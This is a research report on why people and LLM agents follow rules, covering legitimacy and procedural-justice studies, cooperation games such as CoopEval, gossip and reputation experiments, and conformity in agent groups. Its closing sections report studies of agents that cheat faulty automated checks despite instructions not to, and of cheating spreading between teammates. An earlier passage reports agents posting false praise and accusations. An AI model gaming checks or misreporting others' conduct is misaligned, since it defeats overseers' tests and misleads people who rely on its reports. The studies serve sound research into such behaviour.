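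Kimbrough and Vostroknutov suggest that a community could use a burdensome but pointless rule to find reliable members, as some religious groups may do with rules about food and dress. The experiment doesn't test this, because participants didn't know that waiting would affect whom they played with. A free rider who knew could obey the rule to get into a better group.

Respect for rules seems to extend to honesty. Gross and De Dreu (2020) found that people who followed arbitrary rules behaved more honestly than those who broke them, and resisted joining a partner in cheating.

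### Legitimacy and fair procedure

People may also respect a rule because of who made it. The psychologist Tom Tyler centred his research on this idea, known as legitimacy. His *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) argues that people often obey because they think the authorities are entitled to tell them what to do. This is close to Raz's idea of accepting an authority, and differs from thinking that the forbidden act is wrong. Tyler's later summary, *Obeying the Law in America*, notes that some Americans see nothing immoral in copying software or ignoring parking laws; they need another reason to obey.

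Tyler's researchers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in the spring of 1984 to ask what they thought of the police and courts and how far they obeyed the law, and interviewed 804 of these residents again a year later. In *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of Tyler's book, Hamilton (1991) writes that people's own morals and their belief in the law's legitimacy explained whether they obeyed better than self-interest did. Legitimacy in turn depended heavily on whether people thought the authorities followed fair procedures. People cared about having a chance to put their case, regardless of whether they won.

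If this is right, a police force could increase obedience without making more arrests, by listening to people and treating them with respect. But Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, object that researchers have not shown that fair treatment causes people to obey. They first argued this in 2017, and reviewing newer studies did not much change their conclusion. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which find that people who view the police favourably also tend to obey the law. Trinkner (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, explains that people's obedience could instead shape their view of the police. For example, a driver who often speeds may decide that the police are unfair in order to excuse the habit, or because they keep stopping him.

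Interviewing people twice lets researchers see whether a change in attitudes goes with a change in behaviour, but it can't rule out that something else, such as a new job or new friends, changed both. Hamilton also warned that Tyler's most complex analyses used his smallest samples and most needed repeating. Only 291 people in the second round had had a significant personal encounter with the police or courts.

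Later results have been mixed. *Motivating compliance behavior among offenders* surveyed 359 people who had broken tax law three times over the course of the study. It found that fair treatment was associated with later compliance, partly through legitimacy and slightly more through identification with the community. Posch used randomised experiments, which are better at separating cause from effect, and found support for a central role for fair treatment. But *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, which examined the order of events among young offenders, left it unclear whether fair policing makes the police seem more legitimate. Tyler's account is plausible, and officers have other good reasons to treat people fairly, but the size of any effect on obedience is still uncertain.

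Fair procedure may also matter less when people are desperate. Hamilton notes that revolutionary leaders tend to talk about who gets what, and doubts that a government can make up for a shortage of potatoes by letting people complain about it.

In a recent American experiment, compliance with a rule depended little on who set it. *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society* (Suri, Gächter and colleagues, 2026) had supporters of different political parties set the rule. Between 52 and 58 per cent of participants complied whoever set it, although those who felt more hostile to the rule-setter complied less. *Trump Ante Portas* (Feldhaus, Reinhardt and Sutter, 2024) concluded, by contrast, that polarization undermines rule-following.

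### Pleasing the experimenter

Participants who wait at the traffic light may be trying to please the researchers who told them the rule. Psychologists call this an experimenter demand effect and normally try to avoid it. Gächter and colleagues reply that every rule is a demand to do something, so they want to study how people respond to demands. When a reviewer suggested that people might obey to help science, they answered that participants couldn't know whether the researchers hoped for obedience or violations. The instructions also told participants that the fastest route earned the most.

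The first reply is only partly convincing. It shows that obeying an experimenter is a form of rule-following, but not that people would treat a local by-law the same way. An experimenter has invited the participants, is paying them and has presumably thought about the rule. The information-seeking experiment is harder to dismiss for this reason, because its requests did not mention looking for information.

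Another reviewer suggested a more selfish motive. Workers on Mechanical Turk need good ratings to get more work, and might have feared a bad rating if they broke the rule. Gächter and colleagues had no direct evidence on this, but pointed out that students in a laboratory, who had no ratings to protect, behaved much the same. Other researchers have found similar rates of rule-following with different people and tasks.

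| Participants | Task | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| 103 students in a Nottingham laboratory | Traffic light | 60% |
| People aged 10 to 20 in a Berlin laboratory | Traffic light | 53% |
| 363 Americans online | Traffic light | 58% |
| 192 Swedes online | Waiting for a cross to disappear | 55% |
| 1,138 people in five countries | Putting balls in the bucket that pays less | 56% |

The ball task also answers the objection that the traffic light task mainly measures patience. Patient people were more likely to wait for green, but putting a ball in a bucket requires no waiting. *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) also removed the waiting. Its 7,033 participants chose between a path that paid a dollar and one that paid 50 cents, and the rule was to take the lower-paying path. Compliance was again high overall, and fell when people saw one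 of seven peers break the rule. It made no difference whether the violator belonged to the participant's own group. The researchers had formed the groups according to how people saw the colours of a dress in a well-known photograph.

When Gächter and colleagues returned to Mechanical Turk in 2021 to repeat the experiment, compliance was much lower than in the other runs, at 25 per cent of 381 participants. They distrust this result because 60 per cent of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40 per cent said they had done a similar task before. Without these people, only 40 participants remained in the traffic-light task. It is reasonable to give the result little weight, but it suggests that obedience to a pointless rule may wear off as people get used to it. Those who remembered a similar task complied 15 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent of newcomers.

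### Small stakes

Participants do notice tiny sums, even though few people would worry much about losing 50 cents. In the experiment on looking for information, a one-cent fee cut the share who looked from 37 to 18 per cent. We can't infer from this what they would do if obeying meant giving up a month's pay. Results with Engel's sliders suggest that fewer would obey, although his participants could earn at most €9 in total.

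Evidence from outside the laboratory gives the experimental results some support. About a fifth of the Bavarian church members paid their tax in full although nobody enforced it, close to the share of participants who waited at the traffic light whatever others did or thought. The match may be a coincidence, since the tax paid for something useful while waiting at the light served no purpose. Most real rules have a purpose that people can see, so the experiments may understate respect for rules. Gächter and colleagues add that obedience can do great harm when people follow orders to commit atrocities.

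### Respect as a habit left by past sanctions

A defender of the penalty view can accept all these results and still argue that penalties explain them. Parents and teachers punish children for breaking rules long before the children can judge which rules matter. By adulthood, people may obey without thinking, even where nobody can punish them. This explanation fits Gächter and colleagues' finding that people prone to shame were more likely to follow the rule, and Bicchieri's suggestion that people carry norms from closely watched settings into new ones.

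The abstract tasks show that the habit, if it is one, extends well beyond traffic lights. They don't show where it came from, because every participant grew up among people who enforced rules. If respect for rules is only a leftover of punishment, it should fade when punishment stops. It did not fade over three rounds of the traffic-light task. Among people who did the task alone and had answered the questions about money, 50 per cent waited in the first round, 63 in the second and 59 in the third. But three rounds take only a few minutes, and fading may take longer, since the diplomats in New York committed more parking violations the longer they stayed.

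Even if past penalties created the habit, they don't explain a particular act of obedience in the way that a present threat does. Someone who waits at a red light out of habit will wait whether or not there is a camera. The origin of the habit matters more over a generation. If children learn to respect rules mainly through punishment, obedience could remain widespread for years after a society stopped enforcing its rules before declining.

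## Do AI agents cooperate when it pays them to?

Theories of repeated dealings and reputation assume only that players want to do well for themselves, so they should also apply to LLM agents. An agent told to earn as much as it can should defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but cooperate if the players will probably meet again or if future partners will hear how it behaved.

Early experiments suggested that models cooperate less the better they reason. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a repeated public goods game in which players could choose between a group with fines and a group without. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, tended to free-ride, while some ordinary chat models kept cooperation high. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado reported a similar pattern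 that year. If the pattern held generally, agents would cooperate less as models improved.

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had already found large differences between models in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents played the donation game over successive generations. The highest earners survived into the next generation, and new agents based their strategies on those of the survivors. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had the highest average scores, followed by groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and then groups of GPT-4o agents. But self-interest doesn't explain Claude's success well. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the game had a fixed length, so selfish players who reasoned correctly would have given nothing.

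### Six models and four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to compare several ways of making cooperation pay. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning switched on and one without. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points. They did not name the games and called the moves "A0" and "A1", so that models would have to work from the payoffs instead of recalling a textbook. (Gemini recognised "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" at least once anyway.)

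The agents played four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used throughout this report. Another was a public goods game for three players, in which each unit contributed became 1.5 units and was split equally, so the contributor got back only 0.5. A third was the trust game, in which an investor decided whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

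In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices matched, each seller earned that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earned that price plus 2, and the other earned the lower price minus 2. If both sellers name 5, each earns 5, but a seller who names 4 against 5 earns 6. A seller also earns more by naming 3 against 4, or 2 against 3, than by matching the other's price, so two selfish sellers end up at 2.

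When agents played a game only once, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about 80 per cent of cases. Gemini without reasoning and Qwen3-30B defected like the rest, so free-riding no longer distinguishes reasoning models from others. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models partly on reasoning that earlier models produced. The models had instructions to maximise their own points in a single meeting, and defecting is the correct way to do that, so the result doesn't show that they are selfish.

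The researchers then tested repetition, in which agents kept the same partners, knew there was an 80 per cent chance of another round, and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. This is enough to make cooperation in an agent's own interest. A player in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 by defecting, but can expect to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95, if the partner responds by defecting for the three rounds in which the betrayal stays visible.

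In the reputation setting, agents changed partners at random every round. In one version, they saw only how their new partner had recently played. In the other, they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had played before those meetings, and so on further back, which could help them tell a justified refusal to cooperate from cheating. The table also includes mediators and contracts, which need more explanation. A score of zero means that everyone defects, and 100 per cent means that everyone cooperates fully.

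| Share of the possible gain achieved | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single meeting | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, longer chains | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
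| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Repetition increased cooperation substantially in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but less in the public goods game. Gächter's point about people may also apply to agents, since a player who stops contributing hurts the loyal members of the group as well as the defectors. But the agents did almost as badly in the traveller's dilemma, which has only two players. In both games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, which Axelrod's successful programs never did.

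### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates the decision to it. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma it cooperates if both players delegate, and defects if only one does. My payoffs are then:

| | Other delegates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **I delegate** | 2 | 1 |
| **I defect** | 1 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates. I only have to trust the mediator, not the other player.

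A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose the players agree that each player who cooperates collects 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each earns 2. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2 and the defector keeps 3 − 2 = 1. Cooperating therefore earns 2 whatever the other player does, while defecting earns 1.

Each agent designed and proposed a mediator or contract, and they all voted on which proposal to use. Delegating to a mediator was optional, and a contract took effect only if every player signed it. The designs were often good. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as profitable as free-riding, whatever the other players did. One sound proposal was often enough, because the other agents voted for it.

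Contracts did better than mediators mainly because the weaker models often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out the best action but still chose at random between it and others to "stay unpredictable".

Both arrangements still depend on enforcement. In the experiment, software transferred the points and played the mediator's promised move, so no agent could sign a contract and then refuse to pay. Outside the laboratory, somebody would have to hold the money or control the agents' moves. A platform operator could do both, but that would be central enforcement. The results give Hobbes some support, since the agents cooperated most when they could not break their agreements. Repetition and reputation are fairer tests of whether agents cooperate without enforcement, and of the two, only repetition produced more than half of the possible gain.

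### What happens when low scorers disappear

People who use AI agents will probably replace those that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues calculated how this might affect cooperation. They started with equal shares of the six models, then repeatedly increased the shares of those that earned more than average against the current mix.

When agents met only once, this reduced the share of the possible gain from 7 to 2 per cent, as GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, disappeared. When they met repeatedly, the share rose from 59 to 99 per cent, and with mediators and with contracts it reached almost 100 per cent. The researchers could not calculate the share for reputation because agents there kept changing partners.

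The rise under repetition is the most encouraging of these results, because no outside party has to carry out a promise. Cooperation rises because models that cooperate with one another earn more once there are fewer erratic partners. But the calculation only recombines games the six models had already played. The models learned nothing new, and nobody introduced an agent designed to exploit the survivors. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations of image scoring, cooperation broke down repeatedly once new strategies could appear, so the 99 per cent figure is probably too high for a market where people keep building new agents.

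### Public gossip

Zhu and colleagues got much better results with reputation. Nine agents played the donation game with c = 1 and b = 5, and no pair met twice. After each decision, the recipient could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent could read all earlier messages.

The researchers compared this with a game without messages. They also compared agents that expected the game to last exactly 36 rounds with agents that expected it to continue indefinitely. In both cases, the game stopped after 36 rounds.

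| Rounds in which the donor cooperated | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat models** | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
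| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

The reasoning models behaved much as the theory predicts for selfish players. They never gave when nobody could find out, and usually gave when other players would hear about it. When they knew which round was the last, they almost never gave, even though the others could still praise or criticise them. But GPT-4o mini gave in nearly every round with gossip, whether or not it knew which round was the last.

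The researchers also varied δ, which is how much agents were supposed to value future rewards. Giving is worthwhile for a selfish player only if δ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here. When δ was 0.1, DeepSeek with reasoning never gave and o4-mini gave 1 per cent of the time. When it was 0.5, DeepSeek gave 80 per cent of the time and o4-mini 97 per cent. GPT-4o mini always gave at both values.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more to incentives than chat models do, but are not inherently less cooperative. This fits DeepSeek and o4-mini very well, but not Kimi-K2, which cooperated in about half of the rounds even when δ was 0.1.

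The prompts described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and explained how to look for an equilibrium. For games with a known end, they advised reasoning backwards from the last round, which leads to defection. The collapse of cooperation in those games is therefore weaker evidence that the models would have decided to defect without this advice. When the researchers removed the advice from the donation game without a known end, DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini cooperated in every round, while Kimi-K2's cooperation rate fell from 73 to 46 per cent.

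Gossip also helped in a simulated market closer to everyday commerce. Six sellers could save money by making poor goods, and six buyers could post reviews. With reviews, DeepSeek with reasoning made high-quality goods 99 per cent of the time, up from 11 per cent without them, and buyers chose the expensive customised product in 95 per cent of cases, up from 8 per cent. GPT-4o mini earned about the same with or without reviews.

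Some agents sent false messages, although nobody had told them to lie. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had defected, and Qwen3-235B denounced one that had cooperated. In a harder test, the researchers added two colluders that always defected, praised each other and made false accusations against everyone else. Most models still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping agents that had repeatedly defected. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that agents can also abuse peer enforcement.

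### Why the two experiments disagree about reputation

Reputation raised cooperation far more in the gossip experiment than in CoopEval. Evidence from both experiments counts against explaining this by the difference in δ, which was 0.99 in most of the gossip experiment and 0.8 in CoopEval. In theory, a higher δ should increase cooperation, because a more patient player has more to lose from a bad name. But when Tewolde and colleagues lowered δ from 0.9 to 0.7 in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation based on partners' own records rose from 32 to 54 per cent. And six of the eight models in the gossip experiment cooperated most of the time even when δ was only 0.5.

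Repeated meetings don't explain the gap either. Agents in CoopEval could meet the same partner again, which gave them an extra reason to cooperate, while the gossiping agents never met the same partner twice.

Payoffs probably matter more. In the donation game, helping creates five times what the helper gives up, compared with only two times in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. Reputation also worked best in CoopEval's trust game, where invested money quadruples.

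The kind of game also affects how much agents cooperate. Zhu and colleagues ran a version in which both players decided at once, which turns each round into a prisoner's dilemma. With gossip and no known end, cooperation ranged from 17 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick to 100 per cent for DeepSeek with reasoning. The average across the eight models was 65 per cent, or 56 per cent without the advice about equilibria. The most comparable figure in CoopEval is 41 per cent, for the prisoner's dilemma with partners' own records. The results of the two experiments are therefore much closer when we compare similar games.

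Part of the remaining difference may come from how the record was presented. CoopEval's agents saw a list of moves and points from the last three rounds, with the moves labelled "A0" and "A1". In the longer version, each entry also included the histories of earlier partners. The gossiping agents instead read sentences that described an act as cooperation or defection and praised or condemned it.

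Zhu and colleagues tested whether wording mattered by replacing the messages with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents weren't told what the numbers meant. Even when they knew 1 meant good and 0 meant bad, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages. As Hadfield and Weingast would expect, agents found it easier to act on a record when they shared an understanding of what counted as wrong.

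CoopEval's agents seem to have had trouble using their records. They reasonably defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history yet. An agent could therefore expect little reward for cooperating. Many agents also had bad records from the start, because models other than Gemini defected in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

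The mix of models may have made this worse. CoopEval's agents met partners running on different models, some of them erratic, while the gossip experiment tested each model among copies of itself. A few unreliable players can damage many records, because anyone who refuses to help them also appears to have defected. The two experiments also had no models in common, so some of the gap may come from the choice of models.

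### How models judge a justified refusal

In CoopEval, agents cooperated less when records were longer, although in theory longer records should protect agents who refuse to help a cheat. The models may have struggled to follow so much history. They may also not see such refusals as justified, even when the record is clear.

Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether moves in a three-player public goods game deserved approval. For each case, they described the payoffs, the move, and whether each player had a good or bad reputation. They put every case to the models 50 times and called the moves "X" and "Y" to avoid loaded words. Both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation. Their judgments were close to image scoring and lacked the distinctions that the leading eight norms make.

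The researchers then gave the models more background. One prompt summarised what the leading eight norms have in common, and another explained that the aim was to find a rule that sustained cooperation and resisted free riders. The models became more likely to approve of withholding cooperation when both of the other players had bad reputations. But when only one did, they usually still disapproved, although the most robust norms call for withholding cooperation in that case too.

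An agent that punished a free rider would therefore often lose its own good reputation with these judges, as Ann did when she refused to help Ben. Milinski's experiments with students suggest that people judge in a similar way, and the models may have picked up the habit from human writing. However, Wei and colleagues tested what models approve of, not how they play. In CoopEval, the agents readily defected against defectors. If agents punish defectors but think badly of others who do the same, bad reputations will spread.

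### Whose interests the agents served

In both experiments, the researchers gave the agents their goals. People bring their own interests to a laboratory game and can spend what they earn, but an LLM agent can't use its points and tries to earn them because its prompt instructs it to. The experiments therefore show how well models can pursue a selfish goal, and are weak evidence of what an agent would do if its user or its training gave it a different one.

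The agents' stated reasons fit this reading. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the agents' written reasoning into 15 categories. Agents most often justified cooperating by saying that they were maximising their own payoff or looking for an equilibrium, and they rarely mentioned conforming to a social norm. But they had been told to maximise points, so an agent with other reasons for keeping rules would have had little occasion to mention them. Written reasoning also may not reveal what produced a decision, and GPT-5.2 was sorting some of its own answers.

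AI companies have since released much more capable models than those in these experiments. If better reasoners follow incentives more closely, as DeepSeek and o4-mini did, newer agents with selfish instructions should cooperate more reliably where reputations work, but also cheat more reliably where nobody will find out. This extrapolates from a few older models, but it is a reason to care about how reputation records are designed.

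To find out why reputation worked so differently, researchers could run the same current models through one prisoner's dilemma and change one feature at a time. Half of the groups would see a table of past moves, and the other half would read messages about the same moves. Within each half, the researchers would vary the benefit of helping from two to five times what the helper gives up, and compare groups of identical models with mixed groups. If the form of the record explains the difference, messages should raise cooperation even when the payoffs and players stay the same.

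A further test would attach each message to a randomly chosen agent and tell all the agents that the assignment is random. The log would contain as much praise and blame as before, but no agent could gain a good reputation by cooperating. Agents that cooperate because it benefits them should then stop, while agents that are only responding to the moral tone of the messages should keep cooperating.

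## Do AI agents keep rules when their peers break them?

Many people keep a rule only while enough others keep it or want it kept. LLM agents might do the same, since they learned from text by people who cared what others thought. But an agent won't meet its teammates again, so it has less reason to care what they think. Games in which researchers tell agents to collect points can't show whether agents heed one another for reasons other than points.

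### Three tests for a norm

In Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm because of what they believe others do and expect. Nobody knows whether language models have such beliefs. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, therefore define norms by behaviour alone, as some researchers do when they study animals. The paper proposes three tests for any group.

| Test | What to check | What a failure means |
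|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Members' behaviour becomes more alike | There is no pattern to explain |
| Upkeep | The pattern disappears when members can no longer reward or penalise one another | Something else produces it, as when animals in a dry place all drink at the only pool |
| More than one possible outcome | Similar groups settle on different patterns | The situation forces a single result |

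Members can uphold a norm only if they can influence one another and each acts as if it has something at stake that the others can affect. A pattern that persists after members stop upholding it still counts as a norm if the same community once enforced it, for example through sanctions.

High-frequency trading shows why the last test is needed. Trading firms profit by reacting to prices before their rivals do, so each firm's speed hurts the others. Between Chicago and New York, a special cable cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Firms put pressure on one another, but in every market of this kind they end up competing on speed. By contrast, a survey of more than 300 Indian villages found that landowners and labourers within a village almost all divided the harvest on the same terms, while the terms differed between villages with similar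 soil and rainfall.

These tests are looser than Bicchieri's definition. Driving on the left passes all three, although it is a convention that every driver benefits from following. A group of agents could therefore pass them even if no agent were willing to give something up to follow a rule.

### Agreeing on a word

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. Two agents at a time each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had access only to its own last five meetings and wasn't told it belonged to a group. Even so, every group came to use a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models.

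Different groups settled on different letters, but they chose some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no clear preference. With only Q and M to choose from, agents running on one Llama model began with each letter about equally often. They then nearly always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. A preference for M appeared only once they had a longer history. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. This made groups more likely to settle on M.

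The researchers also planted agents that always used a different letter from the rest. With enough of them, the whole group switched to that letter. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and the letter, and in one case a group abandoned its letter without any planted agents.

Anagnou and Salge judge that the naming game passes all three tests, although it passes the last only weakly because of the bias towards certain letters. But here too, the agents' reason to match was the points.

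The outcome also depends on group size. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied eleven pairs of words in groups of up to many thousands of agents. To make such large groups practical, they simulated agents that chose words with probabilities measured from four real models. The winning word became more predictable as groups grew. For a given model and pair of words, every group above a certain size that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair.

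Group size matters because random variation averages out in larger groups, so a small bias is more likely to decide the majority. For example, if each agent has a 52 per cent chance of picking one of two words, that word gets a majority of first choices about 58 per cent of the time in a group of 25, but almost always in a group of 10,000.

Anagnou and Salge argue that groups above the threshold no longer have a norm, because only one outcome is possible. That seems too strict. In some of these cases, a group that started with the losing word would also have kept it, and members of a large group have the same reason to match each other as members of a small one.

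### Following a majority that cannot react

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given it. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four small open models for the same effect. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly by itself, then asked them again at the end of a written conversation in which every earlier participant gave the same wrong answer. One model correctly named Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge when asked alone, but switched to King's when the others said King's.

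All the models conformed to some extent, and more often as the majority grew. They were more likely to conform when they had been less sure of their own answer. When the other participants gave a mixture of wrong answers, adding more participants made little difference.

Anagnou and Salge point out that the other participants were only lines of text. They couldn't approve or disapprove of what the model said next, so the conformity fails the upkeep test. Yet the models behaved as if agreeing mattered, which Anagnou and Salge call an emulated stake. This is a tendency, learned in training rather than from instructions, to act as if something matters. People who conform may fear for their reputation. The models learned the behaviour from text by such people but never belonged to the community that rewarded agreement and punished dissent. In the study, models given further training to follow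 instructions conformed less than the versions without it, which suggests that the tendency came from the original human text.

Some of this conformity may come from copying words that kept appearing. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the repeated wrong answers with a one-sentence summary, the models conformed less. The models may also have treated their peers' answers as information, which is sensible when a model is unsure.

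Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested conformity on a question with no right answer. They put six models in an imaginary meeting to vote on whether to display apples or bananas. The prompt gave each model a preference, then reported that its colleagues preferred the other fruit.

| Change to the scenario | Models that then sided with their colleagues more often |
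|---|---|
| The ballot is named instead of secret | 4 of 6 |
| The vote will count in a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| The colleagues will keep working together | 4 of 6 |
| The colleagues have seen the room | 5 of 6 |

The first three changes gave the model a reason to seek its colleagues' approval, and only the last gave it a reason to trust their judgment over its own. The smallest model never conformed. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a named ballot but reacted strongly to the performance review. One Llama model already sided with its colleagues every time the ballot was named, so the promise of further work together couldn't raise its rate of conformity.

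This is better evidence of an emulated stake, because the models responded to how others might judge them. They may only have been acting the part of an employee, but the behavioural definition doesn't distinguish that from caring. The effect may also persist in larger groups. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups got larger.

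These models gave up nothing by agreeing, and none of them broke a rule. Two studies from November 2026 tested agents that had been told not to cheat or had a clear specification to follow.

### After a teammate's cheat is accepted

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents wrote small programs that had to pass a set of automated checks. One check in each task was faulty, so agents could not pass without cheating. They had instructions not to get round the checks and to report the problem if they couldn't finish the task. Agents in a team could read a shared record of their teammates' work.

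The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model in the first 14 experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

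The contrast between 94 and 4 per cent probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The first cheats in those teams arose spontaneously, and a task that led one agent to cheat may have led its teammates to cheat too, even if they hadn't seen the first cheat. When Vaid controlled what the record showed, one accepted cheat raised the same model's cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent. That effect is still very large, but the starting rate is much higher.

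Rejecting cheats helped only partly. The AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. An agent that reads a rejected cheat still learns a method it might not have thought of.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second task, where the record was empty. Of these agents, 70 per cent cheated on the second task, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so the influence seems to have lasted mainly within the original conversation.

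Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. None of the work was labelled. On the first task, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Part of that gap may reflect influence in the other direction, because an agent that keeps cheating also sets an example for its neighbours. On the second task, all 3,055 agents kept the rule, so one cheating agent doesn't always lead others to cheat.

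### Permission from the system

Vaid compares the spread of cheating with research on people, who break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. The results only partly fit this comparison, because much of the cheating needed no teammate. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after being told in one sentence that work passing the checks would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 cheated in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. Agents also copied an accepted cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, and in all 84 when it came from a teammate.

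Agents therefore seem to have responded largely to what the system would accept. If a taxpayer starts filing false returns after learning that the tax office accepts them, we would normally call that a failure of enforcement first and a change in norms second. The experiments also don't show that agents kept cheating because teammates rewarded it or penalised honesty, so the spread of cheating doesn't pass the upkeep test.

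Teammates could still restrain one another. When an unlabelled record showed that one agent had cheated, 61 of 80 others cheated too. That fell to 12 of 80 after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the fault and the rule, and to 2 of 80 after two warnings. In the networks, cheating stayed at 12 per cent with warnings, compared with 30 per cent without them. Warnings did much less when the system had marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. A note that an honest agent left in the record instead of the chat made almost no difference.

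Models differed widely. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases.

### A teammate who only talks

A shared record gives agents a method, an example and an official verdict together. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) isolated the effect of a teammate's words. They formed 420 teams of three agents, each team running on one of seven models, and gave every agent a different programming task with a faulty check. Each team also had a fourth member that followed a script. It was randomly assigned to say that it had cheated and that everyone did so, to say that it had reported the fault honestly, or to stay silent.

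| Agents that cheated | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

Both effects were statistically significant once the researchers compared agents running the same model on the same task. But DeepSeek alone accounts for 2.9 of the 3.3 percentage points that the cheating teammate added to the average, and for about two-thirds of the fall after an honest message.

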